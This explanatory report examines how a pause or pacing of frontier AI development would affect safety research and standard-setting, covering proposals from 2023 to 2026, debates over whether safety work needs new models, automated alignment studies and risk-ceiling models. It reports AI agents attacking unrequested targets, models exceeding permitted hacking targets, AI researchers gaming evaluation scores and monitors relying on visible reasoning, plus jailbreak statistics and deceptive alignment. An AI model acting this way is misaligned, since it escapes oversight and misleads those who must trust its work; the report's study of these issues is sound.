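# How a pause in AI development would affect relative progress in safety research and standard-setting

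## What a pause would change and what is disputed

During a pause in AI development, a company or country stops improving its most capable AI models, though its other work may continue. Proposals for a pause concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build such models or come close, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Supporters of a pause want safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm, to catch up with capability research, which makes models able to do more. Opponents expect rivals to use the time to overtake whoever stops, first in capability and then in influence over the rules. Some recent proposals are instead for pacing, which means slowing capability gains without stopping them.

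### Who stops, and what stops

A pause is unilateral when one company or country stops while its rivals continue, and coordinated when the leading rivals stop together. Anthropic is a recent, partial example of a unilateral pause. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would extend a pause to the whole United States by stopping the construction of data centres there. Leicht, who argues against the bill in *Press Play To Continue*, points out that frontier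 development depends on data centres, so a ban on building them would halt the progress they drive. A coordinated pause by all the leading developers has so far only been proposed.

What the developer stops matters just as much. It can stop training new models, stop using a finished model internally, or withhold the finished model from the public. A developer that withholds a model loses revenue but little technical progress, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis of how Chinese developers would respond to an American slowdown, does not count release delays as pacing. A company that only delays its releases has not paused either, since it keeps improving its best model internally.

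Internal use is harder to classify. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next generation, so a company could keep a model from the public for months and still use it to speed up development. Besides the delay, Anthropic adopted a measure with this in mind. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that for 14 days after the company finishes training a model, it will not use that model for research into the capabilities of the next one.

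Most pause proposals would allow safety work to continue, and some would be pointless without it. UA.News reported that Anthropic moved engineers from capability teams to safety, security and monitoring during its delay. But exemptions can undo part of a pause. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research had continued and would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. A moratorium on data centres is blunter because it withholds new computing capacity from both safety and capability research. Developers could at most move their existing chips from capability work to safety work.

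### Three ways to be ahead

A lead in capability is the number of months by which one developer or country reaches an ability before another. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, argues that if a Chinese developer had reached this level first, the Chinese government could have used the model to break further into American infrastructure. On this view, even a short lead determines whether such a model is used first to attack software or to patch it.

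Safety has two parts, knowledge and practice, which can advance at different rates. Safety knowledge is what researchers know about making models less harmful. Safety practice is how a developer applies that knowledge in its tests, safeguards, thresholds and published commitments. Anthropic's paper cites a test of DeepSeek's model R1-0528 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. When the testers used a well-known form of jailbreaking (phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This result measures the safety of the model DeepSeek released, not how much its researchers know. The paper says that concern about safety is growing among researchers in China but has not produced practices on a par with American ones.

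A pause could also affect who writes the standards. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has called for a new international body to set protocols for new models (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). If governments created this body, it would need first drafts, and a country whose companies had already developed their own tests would have some ready.

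A pause could affect formal standards, binding regulation and de facto standards quite differently. A formal standard is a technical specification that a recognised standards body adopts under its own procedure. Binding regulation is law that a state can enforce against companies. A de facto standard is a practice that others copy even though no standards body has adopted it. Companies may stop copying a developer whose products have fallen behind, while the committee drafting a formal standard carries on with the same members.

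### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of 2026

The public dispute goes back to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter's signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed. The technology news site The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among them.

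The letter called for a public and verifiable pause, coordinated among all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check.

Nine days after its open letter, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), in which it said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also conceded that the governance measures it wanted, which included new regulators and the tracking of large pools of computing power, would take longer than six months. By the institute's own account, then, a pause short enough to prevent rivals from catching up was too short to complete the governance work meant to accompany it. The institute hoped instead that the pause would help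 to channel political will.

The leading developers did not stop. The next large appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came in July from employees of frontier AI companies. An early count listed 1,171 employee signatures, and a later one listed 1,386. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

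This is a smaller request than the one of 2023. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later use and did not ask for any change of pace now. They disagreed about how much good the mechanisms would do. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises a comment by one Google employee, who called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Ilya Sutskever, another signatory, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. The statement is good evidence of how people at the companies see their position, but weaker evidence that their view is accurate, since a company that says it cannot slow down alone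 also excuses itself for not trying.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He insisted that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and he proposed three steps:

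1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and alone.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

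The steps would affect relative progress differently. Using outside evaluators changes safety practice and need not reduce a company's capabilities much. If rivals voluntarily did the same, outside evaluation would become a de facto standard. An agreement among companies in democracies would keep those companies level with one another but would not include Chinese developers. It would also raise a legal problem, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do. Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Only the last step would include China, the country that American opponents of a slowdown worry about.

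Amodei argued that coordinated pacing could allow more time for safety work without giving up the American lead. He combined this proposal with a call for tighter controls on chip exports to China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's *Global Times*. The article's experts see the whole American debate as an attempt to contain China. Amodei also admitted to CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

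People who want to slow AI development have since disagreed about how much time safety research needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that bringing the risk very low will take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. This is probably the most important disagreement on the pro-slowdown side. If a year of extra safety work would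 be enough, a country with a year's lead could in principle pause alone to do it. But no lead now in prospect would cover ten years of work, so a country could pause that long without being overtaken only if its rivals paused too.

### The case against

The day after Amodei's September essay, President Donald Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). On 26 September he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out combining efforts with China, arguing that a leader does not open up its technology (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He therefore objects to coordination as well as to stopping alone. His claim to be ahead "by a lot" does not obviously help his argument, though, because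 a country with a longer lead can pause for longer before anyone passes it.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, he said that a moratorium would lose the American edge over China, with serious consequences for national security, but that companies that want to slow down should do so (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Johnson and Sacks therefore reject a government role in a pause but accept a unilateral pause by a single company, which the July signatories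 said competition makes very hard.

These statements assume that falling behind in capability also means losing influence over norms and safety. Anthropic made the fullest argument for that assumption in its *2028* paper of May 2026, four months before its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. The company wrote that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms for its development and use. It described one version of 2028 in which the United States has tightened its controls on chips and democracies set the norms, and another in which the United States has failed to act, China has caught up or moved ahead, and authoritarian governments set the norms. Anthropic also claimed that a lead protects safety, because close competition pressures companies to release models without prudent testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate for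 fear of falling behind. It thought that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months was within reach.

Anthropic is arguing about its own competitors, and its scenarios are not a record of how countries have come to write standards in the past. Anthropic also conceded that a country with slightly inferior models could still gain the advantage if it put AI to use faster at home and sold it cheaply abroad. This weakens the simple version of the claim, because the rules might then follow the most widely used models, which need not be the best.

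Leicht's objection differs in that he addresses it to people who care about little except catastrophic risk. He thinks present conditions are unusually favourable to safety: progress is limited by hardware that governments can track, several private companies share the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If only the United States paused, computing power, capital and talent would eventually regroup elsewhere, probably outside democratic jurisdiction. Advocates of a pause know this and want a treaty. But Leicht expects a coalition with many other grievances against the industry to pass the domestic moratorium before an election and leave the treaty for later, producing the unilateral pause that even the advocates think is bad. He adds that the proposal is already hurting more modest safety policy, since moderate politicians can condemn it to show that they are not against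 technology. He would rather start with transparency rules, then introduce independent assessment of the companies, and regulate the specific failures that the assessors find. His argument is a forecast about legislation, so it applies much less to a six-week delay that a company imposes on itself.

### The claims that evidence can test

A good deal of this dispute concerns political forecasts that nobody can check yet. Three of the claims in it are more tractable.

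Trump, Johnson and Leicht all hold that rivals gain in capability while a developer or a country pauses. ChinaTalk questions the assumption that rivals advance at a fixed speed, regardless of what the leader does. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and a slower leader gives them less to learn from. How much a pause weakens the leader's position would then depend on the length of its lead and on how much of its followers' speed comes from learning from its models.

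The case against a pause also depends on rivals gaining ground in safety practice and standard-setting. Evidence about capability cannot show whether they would, because a country might lose six months in capability and keep its place on every standards committee, or stay ahead without others adopting its tests.

Advocates of slowing down claim that safety research can continue during a slowdown and may catch up. The Future of Life Institute assumed this in 2023, and Amodei's plan depends on it. He thinks it has become true only with current models, which he calls a gold mine of insight for safety researchers. The claim fails if researchers soon learn all they can from existing models, or if the people and chips that a pause frees go to something other than safety.

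## Whether safety research needs new frontier models

Safety researchers can make good use of a pause only if they can still learn from the models they already have. Whether they can was one of the main disagreements in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI that Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse. Nora Belrose thought it would make things worse. Her first reason was that it would damage alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make models act as their developers and users intend.

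### Belrose's argument and the replies

Belrose reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Researchers have to observe a fault, try a correction and check whether it worked.
2. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general system to observe, and their work achieved little.
3. Alignment research and capability research are hard to separate, because the same advances often serve both.
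4. A pause would confine researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.
5. Alignment research would therefore stall during a pause.

For the second step she relied on the history of the field. Before GPT-3, alignment research was mostly theory and philosophical argument, with occasional toy experiments. By Belrose's account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She thought that some of this work had even done harm, because researchers who had no experiments to test their ideas had become attached to false ones. For the third step she cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. This method made language models better behaved and also much more useful.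 Belrose said that anyone who objected that it was therefore not a real advance in alignment was proving her point.

The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers before 2020 had no general system, whereas during a pause they would keep every model that existed when it began. The second step therefore supports the conclusion only if the fourth also holds, meaning that existing models behave so well that researchers have little left to fix. The third step partly works against the conclusion. If nobody can do alignment research without also advancing capabilities, then a pause that permits alignment research will let capabilities rise a little, and researchers will not be limited to the models they started with.

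Most of the replies concerned the second and fourth steps. Belrose had used Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an example of armchair work that aged badly. Daniel Filan replied that parts of the book had held up, and that it had roughly anticipated where alignment research has since gone. After the long exchange that followed, Alexander thought that Bostrom had made some useful theoretical points, but that most of his guesses about practice now seemed outdated.

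Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, among others, disputed that good behaviour shows good alignment. A model that refuses to say racist things might be deceptively aligned, behaving well towards the people who have power over it while pursuing different goals. This is a serious objection to the fourth step, but it does not obviously favour a pause. If such deception appears only in models more capable than GPT-4, then researchers confined to GPT-4 could not study it, and Belrose would be right that they need stronger models.

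Others replied that researchers still had plenty to do on existing models. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, still dealt largely with models about the size of GPT-2, and nobody had solved jailbreaking. Belrose answered the jailbreaking example by treating resistance to manipulation as separate from alignment, since a person can trick even a well-meaning human assistant. The interpretability example is harder to dismiss, because researchers in that field were years behind the frontier and so evidently weren't held back by a lack of stronger models.

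### When to pause, and how fast to go

Alexander described a proposal, which he called a surgical pause, that accepts part of Belrose's premise. The proposal is that if alignment researchers learn more from more advanced models, developers should save a pause until just before AI becomes dangerous. The pause would end just before the leading company lost its lead. That company could in theory do this without anyone else's agreement. But perhaps nobody would know when dangerous AI was close or how long the lead was. Supporters advise being very conservative about both, which Alexander admits is less a worked-out plan than a request to be strategic.

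A better-timed pause gives researchers more informative models to study, but it does not prevent a compute overhang, which worried both Alexander and Belrose. If chips keep improving while the training of new models is paused, developers can make one large jump in capability when the pause ends. Researchers would have had more time with the last model trained before the pause, but they would miss the chance to study the intermediate models that the jump skipped.

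The speed of development matters as well as the date of a stop. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider whether countries should race to build AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They first explain why safety research might depend on frontier models. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems can do some of the research themselves. But racing reduces both benefits. If it doubles the speed of development, developers replace each model twice as quickly, and researchers have half as long to study or use it. By the time AI reaches any given level of capability, researchers have done less safety work than they would have at the slower pace, even though they have had all the same models.

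This is compatible with Belrose's view that stronger models are worth more to researchers. Suppose a company would otherwise produce four models six months apart. If it produces them nine months apart, researchers gain three months with each model, or twelve in total. If it instead pauses for twelve months after the first model, they gain the same twelve months, but all with the weakest of the four. The value of the pause then depends on how much researchers can still learn from that model, while pacing also gives them more time with the stronger ones. Belrose's objection therefore applies much more to a long full pause than to the pacing that Amodei proposes.

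The argument assumes that a slower developer does at least as much safety research per month. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to do more, because fierce competition encourages companies to use both their staff and their AI systems for capabilities work.

They also argue from a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI that a developer could handle safely with the most capable AI that it has built. Safety research raises the first level, capability research raises the second, and the developer measures both by testing. A test showing that the developer's AI will soon be too capable to handle safely helps only if the developer can stop. A large part of safety research consists of such tests, so it loses much of its value in a race where nobody can act on a bad result. Unlike Belrose's argument, which concerns what researchers can discover during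 a pause, this one concerns whether anyone can use what they discover, so it favours keeping the option of a pause even if researchers would learn little during one.

In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith examines when restraint helps. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He expects automated alignment research to help a great deal, since human researchers are scarce and slow, but thinks the amount of time the AI systems had would still matter. A single company can gain this time in two ways. It can burn a lead, slowing down for as long as it can without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. A company that drops out can keep producing safety research for everyone's benefit, and could probably devote more of its resources to it, but it would no longer be working at the frontier.

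Carlsmith regards alignment research on actual AI systems as the key goal of restraint, so he is wary of plans that stop everything. He thinks the first few years would be the most valuable, because researchers would do the easiest remaining work first. He would rather see restraint applied again at each new level of capability, with developers allowed to continue once they meet set standards, than a single pause after which the race resumes as before. Some advocates of restraint would instead use the time to enhance human abilities, because they expect little from alignment research on present-day systems or fear that it will produce breakthroughs in capability. Belrose's argument has little force against them, because they do not want the research that she says would stall.

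By September 2026 Amodei agreed with Belrose about 2023 but not about the present. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he believes that an extra year or two of work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety research did depend on stronger models for a time, but developers have now built models strong enough to study. Amodei has an interest in this claim because it suggests that Anthropic was right not to slow down earlier. Published research from outside Anthropic provides a more independent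 test.

### Which models safety research needs

Some safety research needs no model, some needs open-weight models, some needs closed models already on sale, and some needs AI companies' newest internal models. No one seems to have counted how many safety papers fall into each group, but individual studies can show what researchers can do without a new frontier model.

Theoretical work could continue through any pause. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) used theoretical arguments to examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. They set aside the possibilities that the AI sabotages the research or that nobody finds a solution, and focused on undetected errors. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks, where people find it hard to judge whether an AI has done well. The AI could therefore produce convincing research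 with systematic errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice, and developers would wrongly conclude that the next model was aligned. Unlike the theory that Belrose criticised, this work concerns a practice that companies have already begun and can test.

Open-weight models are useful to researchers outside the companies because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and inspect or retrain the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research among the benefits of such models. Some researchers work on tamper resistance, which means making it hard for a user to retrain a model into harmful behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that recent methods are effective at making open-weight models resist learning harmful behaviours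 from a few examples. Researchers need access to the weights for these experiments, but they do not need the most capable model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks. If an American company paused alone, and Chinese developers kept up their speed and kept releasing their weights, outside researchers might have open-weight models as capable as the paused company's best within about a year. A coordinated pause that included the Chinese developers would best prevent rivals from overtaking, but it would also deprive outside researchers of new models to study.

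Outside researchers who study closed models depend on what companies sell. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares how often 72 models violated its safety criteria when given the role of controlling a robot that attends to patients. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models. A pause would not have prevented this study if companies had kept their existing models on sale. But given the size of the difference, researchers who work only on open-weight models may find behaviour that is not typical of closed ones.

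One proprietary model, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, did far worse than the rest, with a violation rate of 93.3%. The study's explanation is that the model predates recent advances in safety alignment. This result fits the view that safety improves with each generation of models, but it cannot show whether the improvement required more capable models or only more safety work, because developers introduced both at the same time.

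Some failures appear only when models can act as agents. Anthropic studied teams of AI agents working towards a common goal and found that their solutions were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents. This supports Amodei's point about 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents. But researchers can continue this kind of work on existing agents.

The best evidence for Belrose's position comes from the newest models inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It could not find a single root cause, but it found that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. It suspects that changes to its training environments were responsible. The company has since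 added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going beyond its permitted targets.

In this case Anthropic's own safety staff, with full access to the models, missed a serious problem until the incidents revealed it. Researchers limited to weaker models would presumably have been even less likely to foresee it. But once such a model exists, its developer can keep studying it without training new ones. A pause would still rule out direct study of failures that will first appear in models nobody has trained yet.

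### AI systems as safety researchers

Safety researchers may also need a capable model to do research for them, which need not be the model they study. Researchers connected with Anthropic tried this several times in 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains a model to reduce its safety failures with minimal human help. The agent reduced failures involving sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak.

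In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. The weaker model stands in for human supervisors, and the stronger one for a future AI more capable than humans. Researchers can therefore use existing models to study part of the problem of supervising such an AI, although nobody knows how well the comparison will hold for much stronger systems.

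The most extensive of these studies, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, as the researcher and five small open-weight models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, as the subjects. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Partly because of the warning from Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure, so that success did not depend on open-ended human judgement.

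For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five AI researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the subject for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from a separate evaluator and shared the result with the others before trying again. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from Claude or any other stronger model into the subject. A monitoring model checked their code before each run, and the evaluator disqualified any method that significantly reduced the subject's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

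Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If training raised a model's score on an honesty test from 0.4 to 0.7, the method would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine the three to five benchmarks for each failure. They set the overall score to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so an AI researcher could not succeed by fixing one test and neglecting the others.

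According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The improvements held up on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all the simulated conversations that Petri, an auditing tool, ran to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the AI, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human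 figure is the average of six proposals. The best AI method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Very small models were good enough as subjects for studying failures that researchers can already measure, and the results carried over to somewhat larger models. The model conducting the research, however, had to be capable. Nothing like Claude Opus 4.8 existed in 2023, so a pause then would have prevented this form of safety research, but a pause beginning now would not. The main experiments always used Opus 4.8 in this role, so they cannot show how much a stronger model would add.

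More human guidance did not help either. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 30 runs that started from human ideas performed about as well as 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. But the AI's methods stayed close to published work. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on an earlier technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tested each condition only once. It is therefore unclear how long such a system would keep finding improvements during a pause once it had tried the methods in the literature.

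In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

This gives hope that existing models can help align their successors, but the two models were very close in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 was also working towards a better score on the same type of audit that produced the 65%, and the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training. The experiment needed an unreleased version of a new model as its subject, so a company that had stopped training new models could not repeat it on the next generation.

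Chen and colleagues recognise that their approach cannot deal with failures that have no benchmark. Some of these failures are new at the frontier, and others were too minor in weaker models for anyone to design a test. Belrose's argument still holds for both kinds. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so that each experiment takes far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where researchers get feedback more easily. This is a reason to slow down, because safety researchers need calendar time to run long experiments even when they already have the right models.

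A more capable AI researcher could also be harder to trust. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the AI researchers proposed, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score. No such attempt became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models. If a more capable model hid its cheating better, developers could get more reliable safety research from the models they have now.

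### Whether a paused company could afford the research

A separate objection from Belrose's is that a paused company might be unable to pay for safety research, even if existing models are good enough for it. Customers may move to rivals with better models, and investors may follow, which would leave the company with less money for chips and salaries. It would also lose access to the most capable models, since its rivals would own them.

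The cost of safety research depends heavily on the kind of research. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one AI researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. Running five AI researchers for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips that train the small models. A company with a fraction of Anthropic's revenue could afford this many times over. But that figure covers only the use of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already spent far more to develop. Research on large models, or on agents that work for days, would also cost much more.

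The objection is most serious for a company that pauses alone for a long time. During a short pause, a company can keep selling its existing models while they remain competitive. In a coordinated pause, it has less reason to fear that customers will leave for something better. Amodei likewise expects that developers would lose no commercial advantage under coordinated pacing.

Even then, safety research would not necessarily shrink immediately. Carlsmith expects a company that drops out of the race to have more of its resources available for safety. If it doubled safety's share of its budget from 10% to 20%, for example, its safety spending would fall only if its total budget fell by more than half. Losing most of its revenue would cut the budget that much, but pausing for a few weeks almost certainly would not.

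Companies in a race also probably don't give safety research all the resources they could. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of much more capable AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to reports that it broke this promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. The company had not paused, so revenue lost to a pause cannot explain the reported shortfall. Continued development may earn money for safety research, but companies still have to choose to spend it on that research.

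A paused company can reassign engineers from capabilities to safety, as Anthropic reportedly did during its delay, though they may take time to become useful there. But Belrose expected the researchers least concerned about safety to leave for companies in countries without a pause. Their leaving would advance rivals' capabilities more than it would hurt the paused company's safety research.

If a paused company ran short of money and withdrew its older models from sale, outside researchers could no longer test them. They could still test open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

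## Models of how much safety a delay buys

Researchers could do useful safety work on existing models during a pause, but a delay is worth the lost lead only if that work removes enough risk. Nobody has measured how much it removes. Two economic papers from November 2026 explore what would follow from different amounts, using numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published that August.

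### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project describes four rules that the US government could impose on AI companies:

1. A temporary pause. Companies stop improving their best models, including the ones they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Minimum shares. Companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves about 5% for capability research.
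3. A lag. Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.
4. A risk ceiling. Outside assessors estimate the existential risk that each company creates, and the government caps it, for example at 1% a month.

The group regards the pause as a stopgap and a well-run risk ceiling as the best of the four. It worries that, under a ceiling, companies would pressure the assessors and a government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares are easier to audit, except for the safety share, because most research mixes safety and capability work and a company knows far more about its own research than a regulator does.

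The group would get around this problem by requiring each company to publish the code and results of everything it ran on its safety share, with agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used the share for capability research would fund the work alone, while its competitors benefited. But companies would keep their best production code out of these experiments, which could make the research less relevant to frontier models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress. Publication would also give Chinese developers the results, so the United States could stay ahead in safety practice only by applying the same knowledge better.

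To show how a ceiling might work, the group imagined a period that begins with an Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A ceiling reduces the chance to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about them. It also admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit. Three companies each running that risk would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months.

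### A model of one company

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) turns this example into a mathematical model of a single AI company. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. Both papers are preprints and share most of their equations and assumptions, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

At full speed, the company gives 45% of its compute (its chips and the data centres that run them) to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up as compute grows and as better models help with the research, so progress is slow for a year and then very fast. The company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three of the 18 months.

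Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard has two sources, which Gan takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from operating a model and adds up for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard comes from building a stronger model and depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. A company that slows down therefore accumulates more state hazard but faces the same step hazard. A company that pauses faces no step hazard during the pause, but it still faces state hazard from the model it already has.

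Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Each additional 0.69 units of knowledge halves the hazard. The knowledge lasts, so research on today's model also protects people from later ones. Safety productivity is how much a month of this research reduces the hazard. Gan assumes that half of what a company usually learns comes from models it has deployed and requires no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Devoting all compute to safety increases that share twentyfold, but the company then learns only 2.74 times as fast.

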